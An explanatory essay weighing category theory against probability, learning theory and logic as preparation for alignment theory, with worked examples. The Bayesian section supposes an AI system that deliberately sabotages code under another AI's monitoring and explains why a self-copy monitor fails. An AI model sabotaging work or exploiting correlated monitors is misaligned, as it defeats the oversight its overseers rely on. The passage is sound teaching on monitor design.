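# Should newcomers to alignment theory learn category theory?

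## What category theory is and what alignment theorists do

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies things that compose, such as roads joined end to end, functions applied one after another, and proof steps chained into a longer proof. It dates from the 1940s, and large parts of pure mathematics and theoretical computer science now depend on it. Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work, rather than experiments on existing models, on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Only a minority of alignment theorists use category theory, so people preparing for such work disagree about whether it is worth the months it takes to learn.

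### Roads, prices and handovers

Suppose four one-way roads connect four cities: Porto to Lisbon, Lisbon to Madrid, Porto to Salamanca, and Salamanca to Madrid. A route is any chain of roads in which each road starts where the previous one ended, and staying put counts as a route of length zero. This gives ten routes, of which four stay put, four are single roads, and two are longer journeys from Porto to Madrid. If a freight company does not care which way its lorries go from Porto to Madrid and treats those two journeys as equal, nine routes remain.

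The result is a category. A category has objects (here the cities) and arrows between them, also called morphisms (here the routes). If an arrow *f* ends where an arrow *g* begins, the two compose into a single arrow, "*f*, then *g*". Composition must be associative, so in a chain of three arrows it doesn't matter which pair is joined first. Every object must also have an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow. In the road example, the identity arrow is staying put. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018), a textbook of applied category theory, uses the same square with the same counts of ten and nine. Only routes with the same start and end can be equal, and equal routes stay equal when the same road is added to both. If a road led on from Madrid to Valencia, the two ways of reaching Valencia would be equal too.

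A commutative diagram is one in which all paths between the same two points compose to the same arrow. The square of roads commutes only once the company has made its declaration.

Prices form a category as well, an odd-looking one with a single object. Its arrows are numbers, composition is addition, and the identity is 0. Suppose two haulage firms, Red and Blue, charge these prices in euros:

| Road | Red | Blue |
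|---|---|---|
| Porto to Lisbon | 20 | 15 |
| Lisbon to Madrid | 40 | 40 |
| Porto to Salamanca | 25 | 25 |
| Salamanca to Madrid | 35 | 30 |

A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves composition and identities. Red's price list is a functor from roads to prices because staying put costs nothing, a route costs the sum of its roads, and the two routes that count as the same arrow have the same total price (20 + 40 = 25 + 35). If Red had charged 30 for the last road, those totals would have differed and the list would not have been a functor. Much of the practical appeal of functors is that whoever writes one down has to respect every equality in the source category.

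Next, suppose a shipper can move a load from a Red lorry to a Blue one in any of the cities, for a fee of 10 euros in Porto, 5 in Lisbon, 10 in Salamanca and 5 in Madrid. Sending the load from Porto to Madrid with Red and switching there costs 60 + 5. Switching in Porto and sending it with Blue costs 10 + 55. Both come to 65, and the two totals are also equal on each of the four roads. The four fees are then a natural transformation from Red to Blue, which is a family of arrows, one for each object, that turns one functor into another consistently. In symbols, if *F* and *G* are the functors and α is the family, then for every arrow *f* from *c* to *d*, *F*(*f*) followed by α at *d* equals α at *c* followed by *G*(*f*). If only the Lisbon fee rose, to 6, the equation would fail on the road from Porto to Lisbon, because 20 + 6 does not equal 10 + 15.

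Most categories that mathematicians care about look less like road maps. In the category of sets, the objects are sets, the arrows are functions, and composing two functions means applying one to the output of the other. A partial order is also a category. For example, the whole numbers form a category with one arrow from *m* to *n* whenever *m* ≤ *n*. Arrows compose because *m* ≤ *n* and *n* ≤ *p* imply *m* ≤ *p*, and every number has an identity arrow because *m* ≤ *m*. Since there is never more than one arrow from one number to another, every diagram commutes. Fong and Spivak place orders at one end of a spectrum, where all possible equalities between paths hold, and a road map with no declared equalities at the other.

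The same authors treat a database as a functor into the category of sets. In the source category, the tables are objects, and the columns that refer from one table to another are arrows. A rule such as "every department's secretary works in that department" is declared as an equality between two paths of arrows. The data assign a set of rows to each table and a function to each of these columns. Data that break the rule do not form a functor.

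### From "natural" to applied category theory

The founders of category theory had a narrower aim. In *General Theory of Natural Equivalences*, Eilenberg and MacLane (1945) wanted to say exactly what mathematicians meant when they called a correspondence "natural". Their example is a finite-dimensional vector space *L*, such as the arrows from a fixed point in a plane, and its dual, which consists of all the linear functions that assign a number to each vector. The two spaces have the same dimension, so one can match them up, but the matching depends on a choice of coordinates. Matching *L* with the dual of its dual requires no such choice, because each vector *x* corresponds to the instruction "evaluate the function at *x*", and this rule works for all finite-dimensional vector spaces at once.

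Eilenberg and MacLane called the second matching natural because it agrees with every linear map between spaces, in the same sense that the handover fees agreed with every road. They could then prove that no natural matching exists between a space and its single dual. Such a matching would give a rule that assigns a number to each pair of vectors and is unchanged by every invertible linear map, but doubling all the vectors is such a map and multiplies those numbers by four. They needed functors to define "natural", and categories to define functors. Their work began with a technical point in homology theory (roughly, the algebra of holes in shapes), where they had to know when a correspondence still holds after passing to a limit.

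For about its first fifteen years, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Theory* (1996), it was unclear whether category theory was more than a convenient language. Alexander Grothendieck changed that in 1957, when he used categories to build general theories that he then applied to geometry. In 1958 Daniel Kan published the idea of an adjunction, a pair of functors in opposite directions whose arrows correspond exactly, and by the early 1970s category theorists saw it as central. Logicians took up the subject in the 1960s, and computer scientists have used it since the 1980s to give programming languages a precise meaning.

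Applied category theorists try to model systems outside pure mathematics, such as databases, circuits, epidemics, games and learning algorithms, in the same way. They hope that if each part of a model has a precise interface, specialists can build the parts separately and join them without error. Fong and Spivak argue, for instance, that functors let an engineer prove in advance that data moved from one database to another will fit. People in the industry believe that more than half of data migration projects fail.

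Applied category theory is a small field. Wolchover reports in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, a March 2026 essay in *Quanta Magazine*, that more than 100 mathematicians have joined it since 2011, and that it has a journal, an institute (the Topos Institute in Berkeley) and a research programme funded by the British government. Srinivasan (2026), in *ACT 2026*, announced the field's ninth annual conference, in Tallinn in July; the first was in Leiden in 2018. ACT 2026's *Accepted papers and talks* (2026) has 57 entries. In one of them, Eugenio Llanos and colleagues count 13,392 researchers who have published on category theory of any kind, so the applied branch is small even within category theory.

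Applied category theory has had mixed results so far. Wolchover's best example is StockFlow, a software package that lets epidemiologists build separate models of an outbreak and compose them into a larger one. One mathematician told her it was "serious stuff", but it is not yet widely used among epidemiologists. In climate science, which John Baez had in mind when he called for "green" mathematics in 2011, applied category theorists have made no progress, partly because the existing models work well enough. Amar Hadzihasanovic, a category theorist in Tallinn, told Wolchover that when he and his colleagues offer to rebuild someone's model on better principles, the modellers ask how long it will take. Another practitioner, Matteo Capucci, told her it was "a bit true", though not completely, that applied category theorists are underdogs and nobody likes them.

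When Zelko (2025), in *Clarification about ACT Conference CfP*, asked how much theory and how much application a paper for the applied category theory conference should have, Baez replied that the ideal paper uses category theory to help solve a problem, not just restate it. This is a good test for AI work too, where it is easy to restate a problem in category theory but hard to gain anything by doing so.

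### What alignment theorists work on

One problem in alignment is that human values are complex and depend on context, so nobody knows how to write them down formally without errors that might be serious. Another is that an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to resist shutdown or modification, since either would stop it from reaching the goal. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, lists 24 research agendas under the first problem and 6 under the second. Much of that work is experimental. A newcomer who wants to do theory might join one of four kinds of work.

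Agent foundations is the study of what agents, goals, beliefs and abstractions are. A central theme is embedded agency, which is research on agents that are part of the environment they reason about. The classical theory of rational choice treats the agent as separate from its environment.

Some alignment theorists, chiefly Vanessa Kosoy in her learning-theoretic agenda, try to base alignment on a mathematical theory of learning agents, with theorems about what such agents can achieve and under which assumptions.

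Work on natural abstraction, which John Wentworth started, is about whether different minds studying the same world will arrive at the same high-level concepts. Its main technical object is the natural latent, a hidden variable that accounts for the dependence between parts of a system and can be recovered from different subsets of those parts.

Formal verification of AI systems aims to prove that a system will meet a specification, given a model of the world. Applied category theorists already have jobs in this field. Capucci and Hadzihasanovic are both part of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, which Wolchover describes as building formal models of complex systems, such as power grids, for an AI to practise on. People disagree about whether verification can achieve its aim. *Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems*, an essay on the safety of language models,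 supports investment in such research, but its author doubts that anyone can give strong assurances, or give them in time, about a system that was not designed for verification.

Alignment theorists use category theory unevenly. Much alignment theory first appears on the forum LessWrong, whose wiki entry *Category theory*, by Chimes, sets out the standard definitions. Twenty-nine forum posts carry the same tag. They include Scott Garrabrant's series on Cartesian frames, which models agency as a table of an agent's options, the environment's options and the resulting worlds. Others are a long explanation of the plan behind Safeguarded AI and some introductions to the mathematics. That is a small number of posts for several years, about what one would expect if a few people find category theory indispensable and the rest do without it.

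### Ten hours or two years

"Learning category theory" can mean very different amounts of work, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different amounts in mind.

The lowest level is reading fluency. Someone at this level can meet the words "functor" or "commutative diagram" in a paper, work out what the sentence claims and follow the argument in outline, but could not have produced the argument. Reaching this level probably takes ten to thirty hours for a reader who is comfortable with proofs. Fong and Spivak compare a reader who skips the exercises to a tourist on a bus who listens to the guide on and off, and they see nothing wrong with reading that way.

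Learning to use one part of category theory in one's own work takes longer. The learner has to be able to calculate with a single tool on their own problem and notice when the tool does not fit. The tool might be string diagrams, which draw processes as boxes joined by wires, or lenses, which describe processes with a forward and a backward part. *Seven Sketches* has about 240 exercises, which would take sixty hours at fifteen minutes each, not counting the reading, but they cover many more topics than one tool requires. About a hundred hours for one part seems right, though people will vary a lot.

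Research competence means being able to prove new theorems in category theory or find the right categorical structure for a problem not yet put in those terms. This takes most people years to reach. Tom Leinster's *Basic Category Theory* (2014), which he has taught from in final-year undergraduate and master's courses, is short and deliberately omits advanced topics, so a student who finishes it still has more to learn before doing research. Two entries at the Tallinn conference illustrate the gap between elementary and advanced work. Bart Jacobs and colleagues apply what they call elementary category theory to counting votes. David Jaz Myers and Capucci give a method for certifying that a system is safe by checking its components one at a time, which is close to what some alignment theorists want, and they use "symmetric monoidal loose right modules" over double categories in their abstract.

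More hours of study also don't guarantee that a newcomer learns the material that matters for alignment, since an excellent first textbook could leave it out. Fong and Spivak complained in 2018 that even the best modern introductions, such as Leinster's, had nothing on monoidal categories, which place objects and arrows side by side so that processes can run in parallel as well as in sequence. Much of applied category theory, including string diagrams, starts with monoidal categories.

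Teachers also disagree about how much mathematics students need before they learn category theory. *Categories*, the opening chapter of a recent textbook, describes an older view that students had to understand a large part of mathematics before category theory would make sense. Fong and Spivak say their book might suit a high school student who has not yet seen calculus. Both views can be right, because the definitions require almost no prior mathematics, as the road map shows, but the reasons for caring about them come from examples. A student who knows little mathematics has few examples.

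The question is how far someone with limited months to prepare for alignment theory should go in category theory, in which part of it, and before or after which other subjects. The relevant comparison is with what the same hours would achieve if spent on the best alternative. Someone who studies twenty hours a week for fifty weeks has a thousand hours. Reading fluency would take ten to thirty of them, too few to argue over, while research competence would probably take the whole year and part of the next. The dispute is over whether to spend an amount in between, from a hundred to a few hundred hours, and whether to spend it at the start.

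## The case for learning category theory early

Few people in the field have told newcomers to begin with category theory. The clearest example is *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*, a list posted on LessWrong in 2010, when "Friendly AI" was the usual term for aligned AI. The first of its ten mathematics books is an elementary introduction to categories, and two others are about category theory or use it to teach set theory. When a reader suggested studying algebra and topology first, the list's author replied that the more general treatment of categories did come after both. In November 2011 the author stopped endorsing the list's scope and emphasis, without saying which books were the problem.

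Most of the arguments for learning category theory early come from people who make narrower claims. Some of their reasons support a few days of study better than a few months.

### Moving theorems from one field to another

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that did much of the early work in alignment theory, published a course list for aspiring researchers in 2013. Louie Helm's *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* lists 22 subjects, ending with category theory. Helm valued it as the precise way to check whether structures in different branches of mathematics are the same. He thought it "could hold the keys to importing useful tools" for problems about self-reference, truth and consistency. These problems mattered to MIRI because an AI that rewrites its own program needs a reason to trust the new version, and Gödel proved that no consistent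 formal system containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

A standard example from topology shows what importing a tool involves. No continuous map sends a whole disc onto its rim and leaves every point of the rim where it was. There are infinitely many continuous maps, so nobody can prove this by checking them one by one, but homology, the algebra of holes, gives a proof. Homology is a functor, so it turns continuous maps between spaces into maps between groups, preserving composition and identities. It assigns the integers to a circle, because a loop can wind round a circle any number of times in either direction. To a filled disc, which has no hole, it assigns a group that contains only 0. If the map existed, going from the rim into the disc and back would be the identity on the rim. Homology would then give maps from the integers to 0 and back that returned every integer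 unchanged, which is impossible because everything that passes through 0 comes out as 0.

Spivak (2026), in *An attempt to explain category theory to biologists in 15 minutes*, calls this analogy made rigorous and gives an example closer to applied work. In a diagram of boxes joined by wires, each box can hold either a dynamical system (a set of differential equations with inputs and outputs) or a table of numbers. If each system is replaced with a table of its fixed points (the states in which it stays put), combining the tables according to the wiring gives the table for the whole system. Suppose that, for a given input, one system has two fixed points with a low output and one with a high output. A second system has one fixed point when its input is low and three when it is high. If the first feeds into the second, the pair has 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 fixed points, a count that doesn't require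 solving the combined equations.

People who know the subject well warn against expecting too much from this. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan, quoted on John D. Cook's blog in *The mythology of category theory* (2026), says category theory is useful for some purposes in some fields, but that the mythology around it is "mostly wishful thinking and projection". Cook complains that people expect to get something for nothing. In the disc example, somebody first had to invent homology and prove that it is a functor. One of Cook's readers, a self-described recovering dilettante, kept looking for results as good as the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, but found none.

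Karl Popper remarked that a theory that explains everything explains nothing. Spivak replies that one could say the same of all mathematics. He also compares category theory to a stem cell, which does no work until it differentiates into a particular kind of cell. I think the comparison is fair, but it is a reason to learn the part of category theory needed for a particular job rather than the general theory.

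A better reply comes from the philosopher Colin McLarty, whom Cook quotes in *How category theory is applied* (2019). McLarty says that category theory clears away a tangle of individually trivial problems, so that the hard ones stand out and become solvable. Cook suspects that many supposed applications restate ideas already found by other means, but he accepts some exceptions. In *Applied category theory* he reports that categorical thinking guided a designer of LINQ, a language for querying data from inside a program.

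The difficulty for a newcomer is timing, because moving a theorem from one field to another requires knowing a field that has theorems worth moving, and enough of the other field to see where they would help. Someone who has studied neither logic nor probability has no theorems to move. Helm's hope was reasonable, since William Lawvere had proved a theorem in 1969 that covers several paradoxes of self-reference. But those paradoxes come from logic and set theory, and a student would want to learn about them there first.

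### Seeing one system at several levels

Scott Garrabrant, who worked at MIRI, gave a different reason when asked whether its reading list was still up to date. Trying to reconstruct the thinking behind the list, he said that anyone who wants a philosophically solid, reductionist understanding of something should probably start with mathematics, and that anyone working in a field without a settled framework should aim for breadth and foundations. Category theory is relevant because a reductionist has to keep viewing the same thing at several levels.

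In a 2020 introduction to category theory on LessWrong, John Wentworth illustrates this with a pot of water. A microscopic model tracks the position and momentum of every molecule. A macroscopic model divides the water into small cells and tracks the average velocity and temperature of each. You can stir the water in the microscopic model and then take averages, or take averages first and then stir in the macroscopic model. If the two models describe the same pot, both routes should give the same answer. The handover fees in the freight example satisfied this same condition, and the averaging is a natural transformation.

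The condition rules out some models. Suppose the macroscopic model kept only the average temperature of the whole pot. A pot that is hottest at the surface loses heat faster than an evenly warm pot with the same average, so their averages would differ a minute later. Because the model represents both pots identically, no rule for updating the average could make the two routes agree.

But the test only works on levels that someone has already proposed. It doesn't help anyone find the right quantities to track, which is the hard part of research on abstraction. In most real systems, the two routes also agree only approximately, and how closely they agree and how often they fail to agree are questions for probability theory. A defender can reply that a precise test is still useful when people are guessing at abstractions. Researchers at MIRI thought the connection was promising, and their exchanges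 with the Topos Institute led to a summit in May 2021 called Finding the Right Abstractions, which Hirsh summarised.

Garrabrant himself concluded that one should "learn all fields of math", which supports breadth but doesn't give category theory priority over statistics or topology. The levels argument also requires very little category theory, and a reader who followed the freight example has already seen the main definition.

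### Wherever systems compose

In October 2025 a master's student asked an online forum of category theorists whether theorems on categorical structures are ever essential to a non-trivial result in AI, or whether category theory is just a more concise language (Pierre R, 2025, *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?*). The question had come from a professor of category theory. Ryan Wisnesky, who works on categorical databases, replied that category theory "just applies" to any compositional system, the way group theory applies to any symmetric one.

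Category theory's focus on composition appeals to alignment theorists who hope to certify a system as safe by checking its components one at a time. If the success of that approach depends on how the components compose, the mathematics of composition seems worth learning at the start.

Wisnesky conceded in the same message that people usually don't have to use a system's compositional structure, because they are clever enough to manage without it. Wisnesky also acknowledged that twenty years ago database theorists made it a major goal to find out which kinds of logic programming language are closed under composition. They were studying composition directly without thinking of themselves as doing category theory.

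The comparison with group theory is also too generous to category theory. A crystallographer knows from group theory, before looking at any crystal, that its pattern must have one of 230 types of symmetry. Knowing that a system composes implies nothing so specific, because the axioms of a category require only associativity and identities, and almost anything satisfies them. Richer structures, such as monoidal categories with copying and discarding, imply more, but then the learner needs to know which structure their problem has.

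A more serious difficulty is that many properties of interest do not compose. Suppose one haulage firm drives only from Porto to Lisbon and another only from Lisbon to Madrid. Neither can take a load from Porto to Madrid, but if they merge, the combined firm can. A central worry about interacting AI systems is that they could likewise do something dangerous together that none of them could do alone.

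Jules Hedges helped to develop open games, a compositional version of game theory. In an essay discussed in Lambda the Ultimate's *On compositionality* (2018), he contrasts compositional systems with emergent ones and calls compositionality "extremely delicate", but so powerful that it is worth going to extreme lengths to achieve. A few years of trying to apply open games did not make him more optimistic. In *Emergent effects and contextual behaviours in categorical systems theory*, Hedges (2022) repeated his main conclusion from 2020, that realising the promised benefits of applied category theory "is still hard", and added that interdisciplinary work is very costly.

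Category theorists can at least say exactly what goes wrong in the merger. Behaviours of the parts that agree at the boundary combine into a behaviour of the whole, but the whole may also have behaviours that do not arise this way. Hedges would like a mathematical object that measures this gap. Elie Adam's doctoral thesis, which Fong and Spivak recommend, uses cohomology, a close relative of homology, to detect such effects in a fairly general setting. This is promising but well beyond what a newcomer would reach in a few months.

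None of the four people who answered the student named a paper of the kind the professor wanted, though one suggested looking at that year's applied category theory conference. James Deikun thought this was weak evidence against category theory, because hardly any theoretical results of any kind apply to the AI used in practice. John Baez said that in applied work he finds categories useful more as part of a software environment than for their theorems, which often just show that the software makes sense. Deikun's point is fair but only removes a reason for doubt, while Baez gives a positive reason to learn category theory, mainly for people who will build modelling software.

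### Definitions that expose mistakes

In a young field, deciding what to define can be harder than proving anything about it. Joseph Goguen made this point about computer science in the 1989 version of *A Categorical Manifesto*, where he offered guidelines from category theory for judging whether a definition is elegant and coherent. In the 1991 version, quoted in nLab's *A Categorical Manifesto*, he described computer science as young, poorly organised and in need of all the help it could get. He also wrote that once people have formulated the concepts correctly, proofs often "just happen". Alignment theory in 2026 fits the description of a young, poorly organised field at least as well as computer science did then, since it has no agreed definition of an agent or a goal.

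Some users report this kind of benefit in their own work. One commenter on Wentworth's introduction described getting "great mileage" from noticing when a wild idea could not be put in categorical form. The commenter treated such a failure as a red flag that led quickly to the error.

In *Logic and Categories As Tools For Building Theories*, Abramsky (2012) uses the product, the general notion behind ordered pairs, to explain how a definition can work as a test. A product of *A* and *B* is an object *P* with one arrow to *A* and one to *B*. Whenever an object *C* has an arrow *f* to *A* and an arrow *g* to *B*, there must also be exactly one arrow from *C* to *P* that gives *f* when followed by *P*'s arrow to *A*, and *g* when followed by *P*'s arrow to *B*. Abramsky says this definition has "normative force" because one can check a concrete construction against it.

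Suppose an engineer wants a record that combines a temperature reading and a pressure reading. If the record stores only their sum, nobody can recover the temperature, so the required arrow does not exist. If it stores both readings and an unrelated colour, there are several ways to fill in the record, so the arrow is not unique. The definition of a product rules out both missing and irrelevant information. It also applies in categories where products don't look like pairs. For example, in the whole numbers ordered by ≤, the product of 3 and 5 is 3, the smaller of the two.

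This is the argument I find most persuasive for alignment theory, but the test is not very reliable. It can reject a good idea, because the result depends on the category. Abramsky notes that once you have chosen a category, the general definition fixes what a notion such as isomorphism means there, and you need a different category if that meaning doesn't suit your purpose. An idea that fails the test may be confused or may just be in the wrong category, and a beginner will struggle to tell which. The test also passes bad ideas. If Red doubled all its prices, its price list would still be a functor, however far it was from what customers pay.

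Other kinds of formal work might also have caught the same mistakes. Much of the benefit of category theory comes from having to say where each arrow starts and ends. For example, someone who writes that an AI "acts on its preferences" has to decide whether those preferences rank worlds, actions or observations. But a programmer using a language with strict types has to make the same decision, and so does anyone who writes down a probability model. Category theory is more thorough, since it also requires the equations between paths to hold, but nobody seems to have compared people trained in these different ways.

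The textbook *Computational Category Theory*, quoted in *defining things* (2014), calls making definitions the programmer's main task. A reader objected that the main task is to produce maintainable solutions to real problems. This objection is weaker in alignment theory, where the lack of good definitions is one of the real problems, but it still applies to anyone who refines a definition and never uses it.

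### Being ready for applications that do not exist yet

Wentworth's reason for learning category theory, given in the comments on his introduction, is that he expected applied category theory to become a field in its own right in the not-so-distant future. He thought the big applications would come from something other than sets and functions, the usual textbook examples, and he wanted to be able to "recognize such applications at a glance when opportunity comes knocking". He therefore explains categories as paths in graphs, such as chains of web links, friends of friends and journeys by air, which are easy to spot in the world.

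Wentworth criticized the existing applications of category theory and predicted better ones, so his enthusiasm is not a defense of his own field. He had given up on the subject a couple of times before, and came back because people he thought were smart kept saying it was powerful in ways that sounded related to his research.

Wentworth's forecast is hard to test because he gave no date and did not say what would count as a big application. Applied category theory has arguably become a field, but nearly seven years later its practical record is still mixed. Newcomers also may not need to prepare in advance, since anyone who finds a major application will publish it, and everyone else can learn the relevant part then. Wentworth could reply that the person who finds it must already know some category theory, and that an alignment theorist is more likely than a category theorist to notice an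 application to alignment.

I think that reply works, but it only justifies a small investment. Recognising a category at a glance is close to reading fluency. Wentworth was a few weeks into his latest attempt to learn category theory when he published the introduction.

### What would justify months

Spivak told MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) that he and his co-teacher covered all of *Seven Sketches* in 14 hours of class, and that 21 or 28 hours would have been better. With problem sets, the material would take a good student perhaps two or three weeks of full-time work. Anyone who recommends spending months on category theory has to show what a newcomer gains after those first weeks.

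*Is Category Theory Practical?* proposes a demanding standard for an application. Category theory has undoubtedly been applied if one of its theorems, which you probably would not have come up with otherwise, shows that something is true of a real problem. The essay tentatively accepts looser standards too, and for someone choosing what to study, catching a mistake should count as much as proving a theorem. The best evidence would be cases where an alignment theorist with several months of category theory proved a result or found an error that a colleague with two weeks of it would probably have missed. There would have to be enough of these cases to compete with what the same months spent on probability or logic would have produced.

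Anyone who argues for starting early also has to show that months spent on category theory are worth more at the beginning than later, for example because students who know it learn their next subjects faster. The most likely early benefit is learning to catch errors, a habit that improves with practice and could help in every later subject. So far, the evidence for this benefit in alignment theory is a few people's reports about their own thinking.

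## The case for probability, learning theory and logic first

Most study plans for alignment theory leave category theory out or list it as optional. The argument is that agents hold beliefs, learn from data and reason about one another, and that probability, learning theory and logic already contain theorems about these activities. A newcomer who starts with these subjects can use the results straight away.

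### What the guides recommend

John Wentworth wrote his *Study Guide* (2021) for students who want to do technical, fairly theoretical work on agency and alignment. He estimates that he spent five or six years studying the material, beginning in high school. The guide covers dozens of subjects, including linear algebra, convex optimization, Bayesian probability, causality, information theory, economics, biology and statistical mechanics, but not category theory, although he had published an introduction to it the year before. He warns students about areas that "advertise extreme generality, but are rarely useful in practice", and says a lot of high-level mathematics is like this.

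Wentworth doesn't name category theory in that warning, but the omission may mean little. When a reader pointed out that algorithmic information theory was also missing, he replied that he had read the recommended textbook early on and completely forgotten about it. Another reader, who had studied what was on the list, returned after four years and named category theory as the one extremely useful modelling tool it lacked. This supports learning category theory at some stage, but it is weak evidence for learning it first, because this reader also had a grounding in applied mathematics and was still waiting to see whether any of it would help to improve the world.

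Of the three subjects, Wentworth's guide recommends only probability in depth. It has no entry for learning theory, and when someone asked about the subject in the comments, the respondent said that, as far as they knew, the field had never produced a practically useful result. Wentworth thinks the core concepts of logic are important but sees little value in proving everything carefully.

Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* lists set theory, computability and logic, probability, probabilistic inference, statistics, machine learning and artificial intelligence as basics. For readers who want a theoretical approach to machine learning, Soares suggests the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*. Category theory comes near the end, under "Other Tools", which he considers unnecessary for understanding MIRI's active research but often useful for doing new research. This placement doesn't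 dismiss category theory, since linear algebra is in the same group and hardly anyone would tell a newcomer to skip it. MIRI has only lightly updated the guide since 2015, and Soares wrote it for people who wanted to work on MIRI's problems at that time.

In a 2019 update, MIRI quoted Scott Garrabrant's two answers to what mathematics to study for agent foundations. His first answer was that the introductory class in every subfield had helped him, while later classes had helped much less. His second was to learn enough to understand all fixed point theorems, which guarantee that certain kinds of maps leave at least one point unmoved. He thought the two answers were very similar because these theorems appear all over mathematics. If the first answer is right, newcomers should take an introductory class in category theory, but they should take introductory classes in probability and logic before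 a second class in category theory.

People who now teach the subject make similar choices. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course in Toronto, draws on statistics and probability, learning theory, geometry, optimization, game theory and logic. Roth's graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, covers voting theory, calibrated prediction, debate between AI systems and competition among them. The Moonshot Alignment Program lists probability, decision theory, propositional logic, measure theory and theoretical computer science for its track in theoretical agent foundations. Category theory does not appear in any of these three course outlines. Vanessa Kosoy has a separate *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* for people who want to join her programme.

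This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Wentworth observes that alignment researchers give very different advice, and that the advice usually follows the path each of them took into the field. Roth, for example, works on learning and game theory and teaches a course on them. If more category theorists taught alignment, more courses would probably include category theory. A better test is what a student can do after learning some of each subject.

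### One Bayesian update

Suppose a company has one AI system write code and another monitor it for deliberate sabotage. One submission in a thousand contains sabotage, and the monitor flags 90% of the sabotaged submissions and 2% of the rest. A flagged submission then has only about a 4% chance of being sabotaged, though an engineer might think sabotage is likely because the monitor is usually right.

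Out of 100,000 submissions, 100 contain sabotage, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 honest submissions. The chance that a flagged submission contains sabotage is therefore only 90 in 2,088, or about 4%.

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer and is easier to extend. The engineer starts with the odds of sabotage before the check, 1 to 999, and multiplies them by 45, because a flag is 45 times as likely on sabotaged code as on honest code (90% divided by 2%). The new odds are 45 to 999. If a second monitor with the same error rates also flags the submission, the engineer multiplies by 45 again and gets 2,025 to 999, or a 67% chance of sabotage.

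The second multiplication is valid only if the monitors err independently, both on honest code and on sabotaged code. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, it always agrees with it, and the chance remains 4%. This condition is an example of conditional independence, in which two things may be correlated but become independent once a third fact is known. Someone who plans to monitor an AI model with a copy of itself can make a serious mistake by overlooking this.

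Conditional independence is also half of the definition of Wentworth's natural latents. If a hundred monitors with unrelated faults check the same code, their flags are correlated only because they all depend on whether the code contains sabotage. The flags are therefore independent once that fact is known, and any fifty of them are enough to infer it almost certainly. A variable that meets both conditions, at least approximately, is a natural latent. A newcomer needs to know conditional independence to understand this definition, but doesn't need category theory.

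### How many examples a learner needs

Learning theorists ask when success on past data justifies confidence about new data. One of the simplest answers, which appears early in *Understanding Machine Learning*, concerns a learner that chooses from a finite list of rules, *H*. One rule on the list is perfectly correct. The learner sees *m* examples, drawn independently from the same source that will supply the later cases, and picks any rule that fits them all. To be confident, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the chosen rule will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases, it is enough to have

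*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

Here |*H*| is the number of rules on the list and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the learner must predict whether a user would approve of an action, and considers 2²⁰ rules, a little over a million. The rule it picks should be wrong at most 5% of the time (ε = 0.05), and the risk of picking a worse rule should be at most 1% (δ = 0.01). Then ln |*H*| is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.61. Their sum, 18.47, divided by 0.05 is about 369.4, so 370 examples suffice.

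The proof starts with a bad rule, meaning one that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. Such a rule fits a single random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all *m* examples with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*|*e*^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

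The length of the list matters surprisingly little. Doubling the number of rules requires only 14 more examples, but halving the tolerated error rate doubles the number of examples.

The same formula shows why some people are contemptuous of learning theory. If every possible setting of a small neural network with a million 32-bit parameters counts as a rule, the formula requires about 440 million examples. Yet networks of that size often learn to classify images well from tens of thousands. The bound is correct but far too high to be useful, so something other than the number of rules must explain why such networks work.

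For alignment, the conditions of the theorem are at least as important as the number of examples. If a company trains an assistant on ordinary office work and then puts it in charge of a power grid, 370 examples guarantee nothing, because the new cases come from a different source. The guarantee also fails if none of the million rules captures what the user wants. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, organises its account of learning theory around failures like these, including shifts in the inputs, adversarial prompts and badly specified rewards. The institute hopes to find warning signs that predict failure, proofs that some goals are impossible, and new designs for algorithms. A theorist can value such results even if they have never helped an engineer train a better model.

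Researchers are also trying to explain why real networks succeed despite the pessimistic bounds. One approach, singular learning theory, relates how a network learns to the geometry of its parameter settings. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that the AI safety start-up Resolution had AI agents write a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities, a theorem behind that theory. It took about a week, $135,000 and 600,000 lines of code. The theorem comes from algebraic geometry, where category theory is an everyday tool, so a few learning theorists may end up needing category theory, but they would come to it through a problem in learning.

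### Agents that read each other's proofs

In logic, Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a formal system containing basic arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only if it can already prove *P*. This is the strangest of the three results. Accepting that sentence for every *P* amounts to trusting one's own proofs, which one would expect a reasonable system to do.

To see how strong this is, let *P* be "0 = 1". A system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would prove that 0 = 1. Gödel's result about consistency follows immediately.

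For an AI that designs its own successor, this causes a difficulty that Soares calls the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the successor will act only when it has proved the action safe. Before switching it on, the first AI wants to be sure that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If the two use the same formal system, the first AI can establish this for a given action only if it can itself prove that the action is safe. But it was building a more capable successor to avoid having to check every action in advance. MIRI's researchers found partial ways around the obstacle, but they also found that a system that trusts itself too much can become unsound, which leaves little room for a solution.

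Löb's theorem can also have encouraging consequences. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Suppose the players are two programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. This looks like a stalemate, with each waiting for the other.

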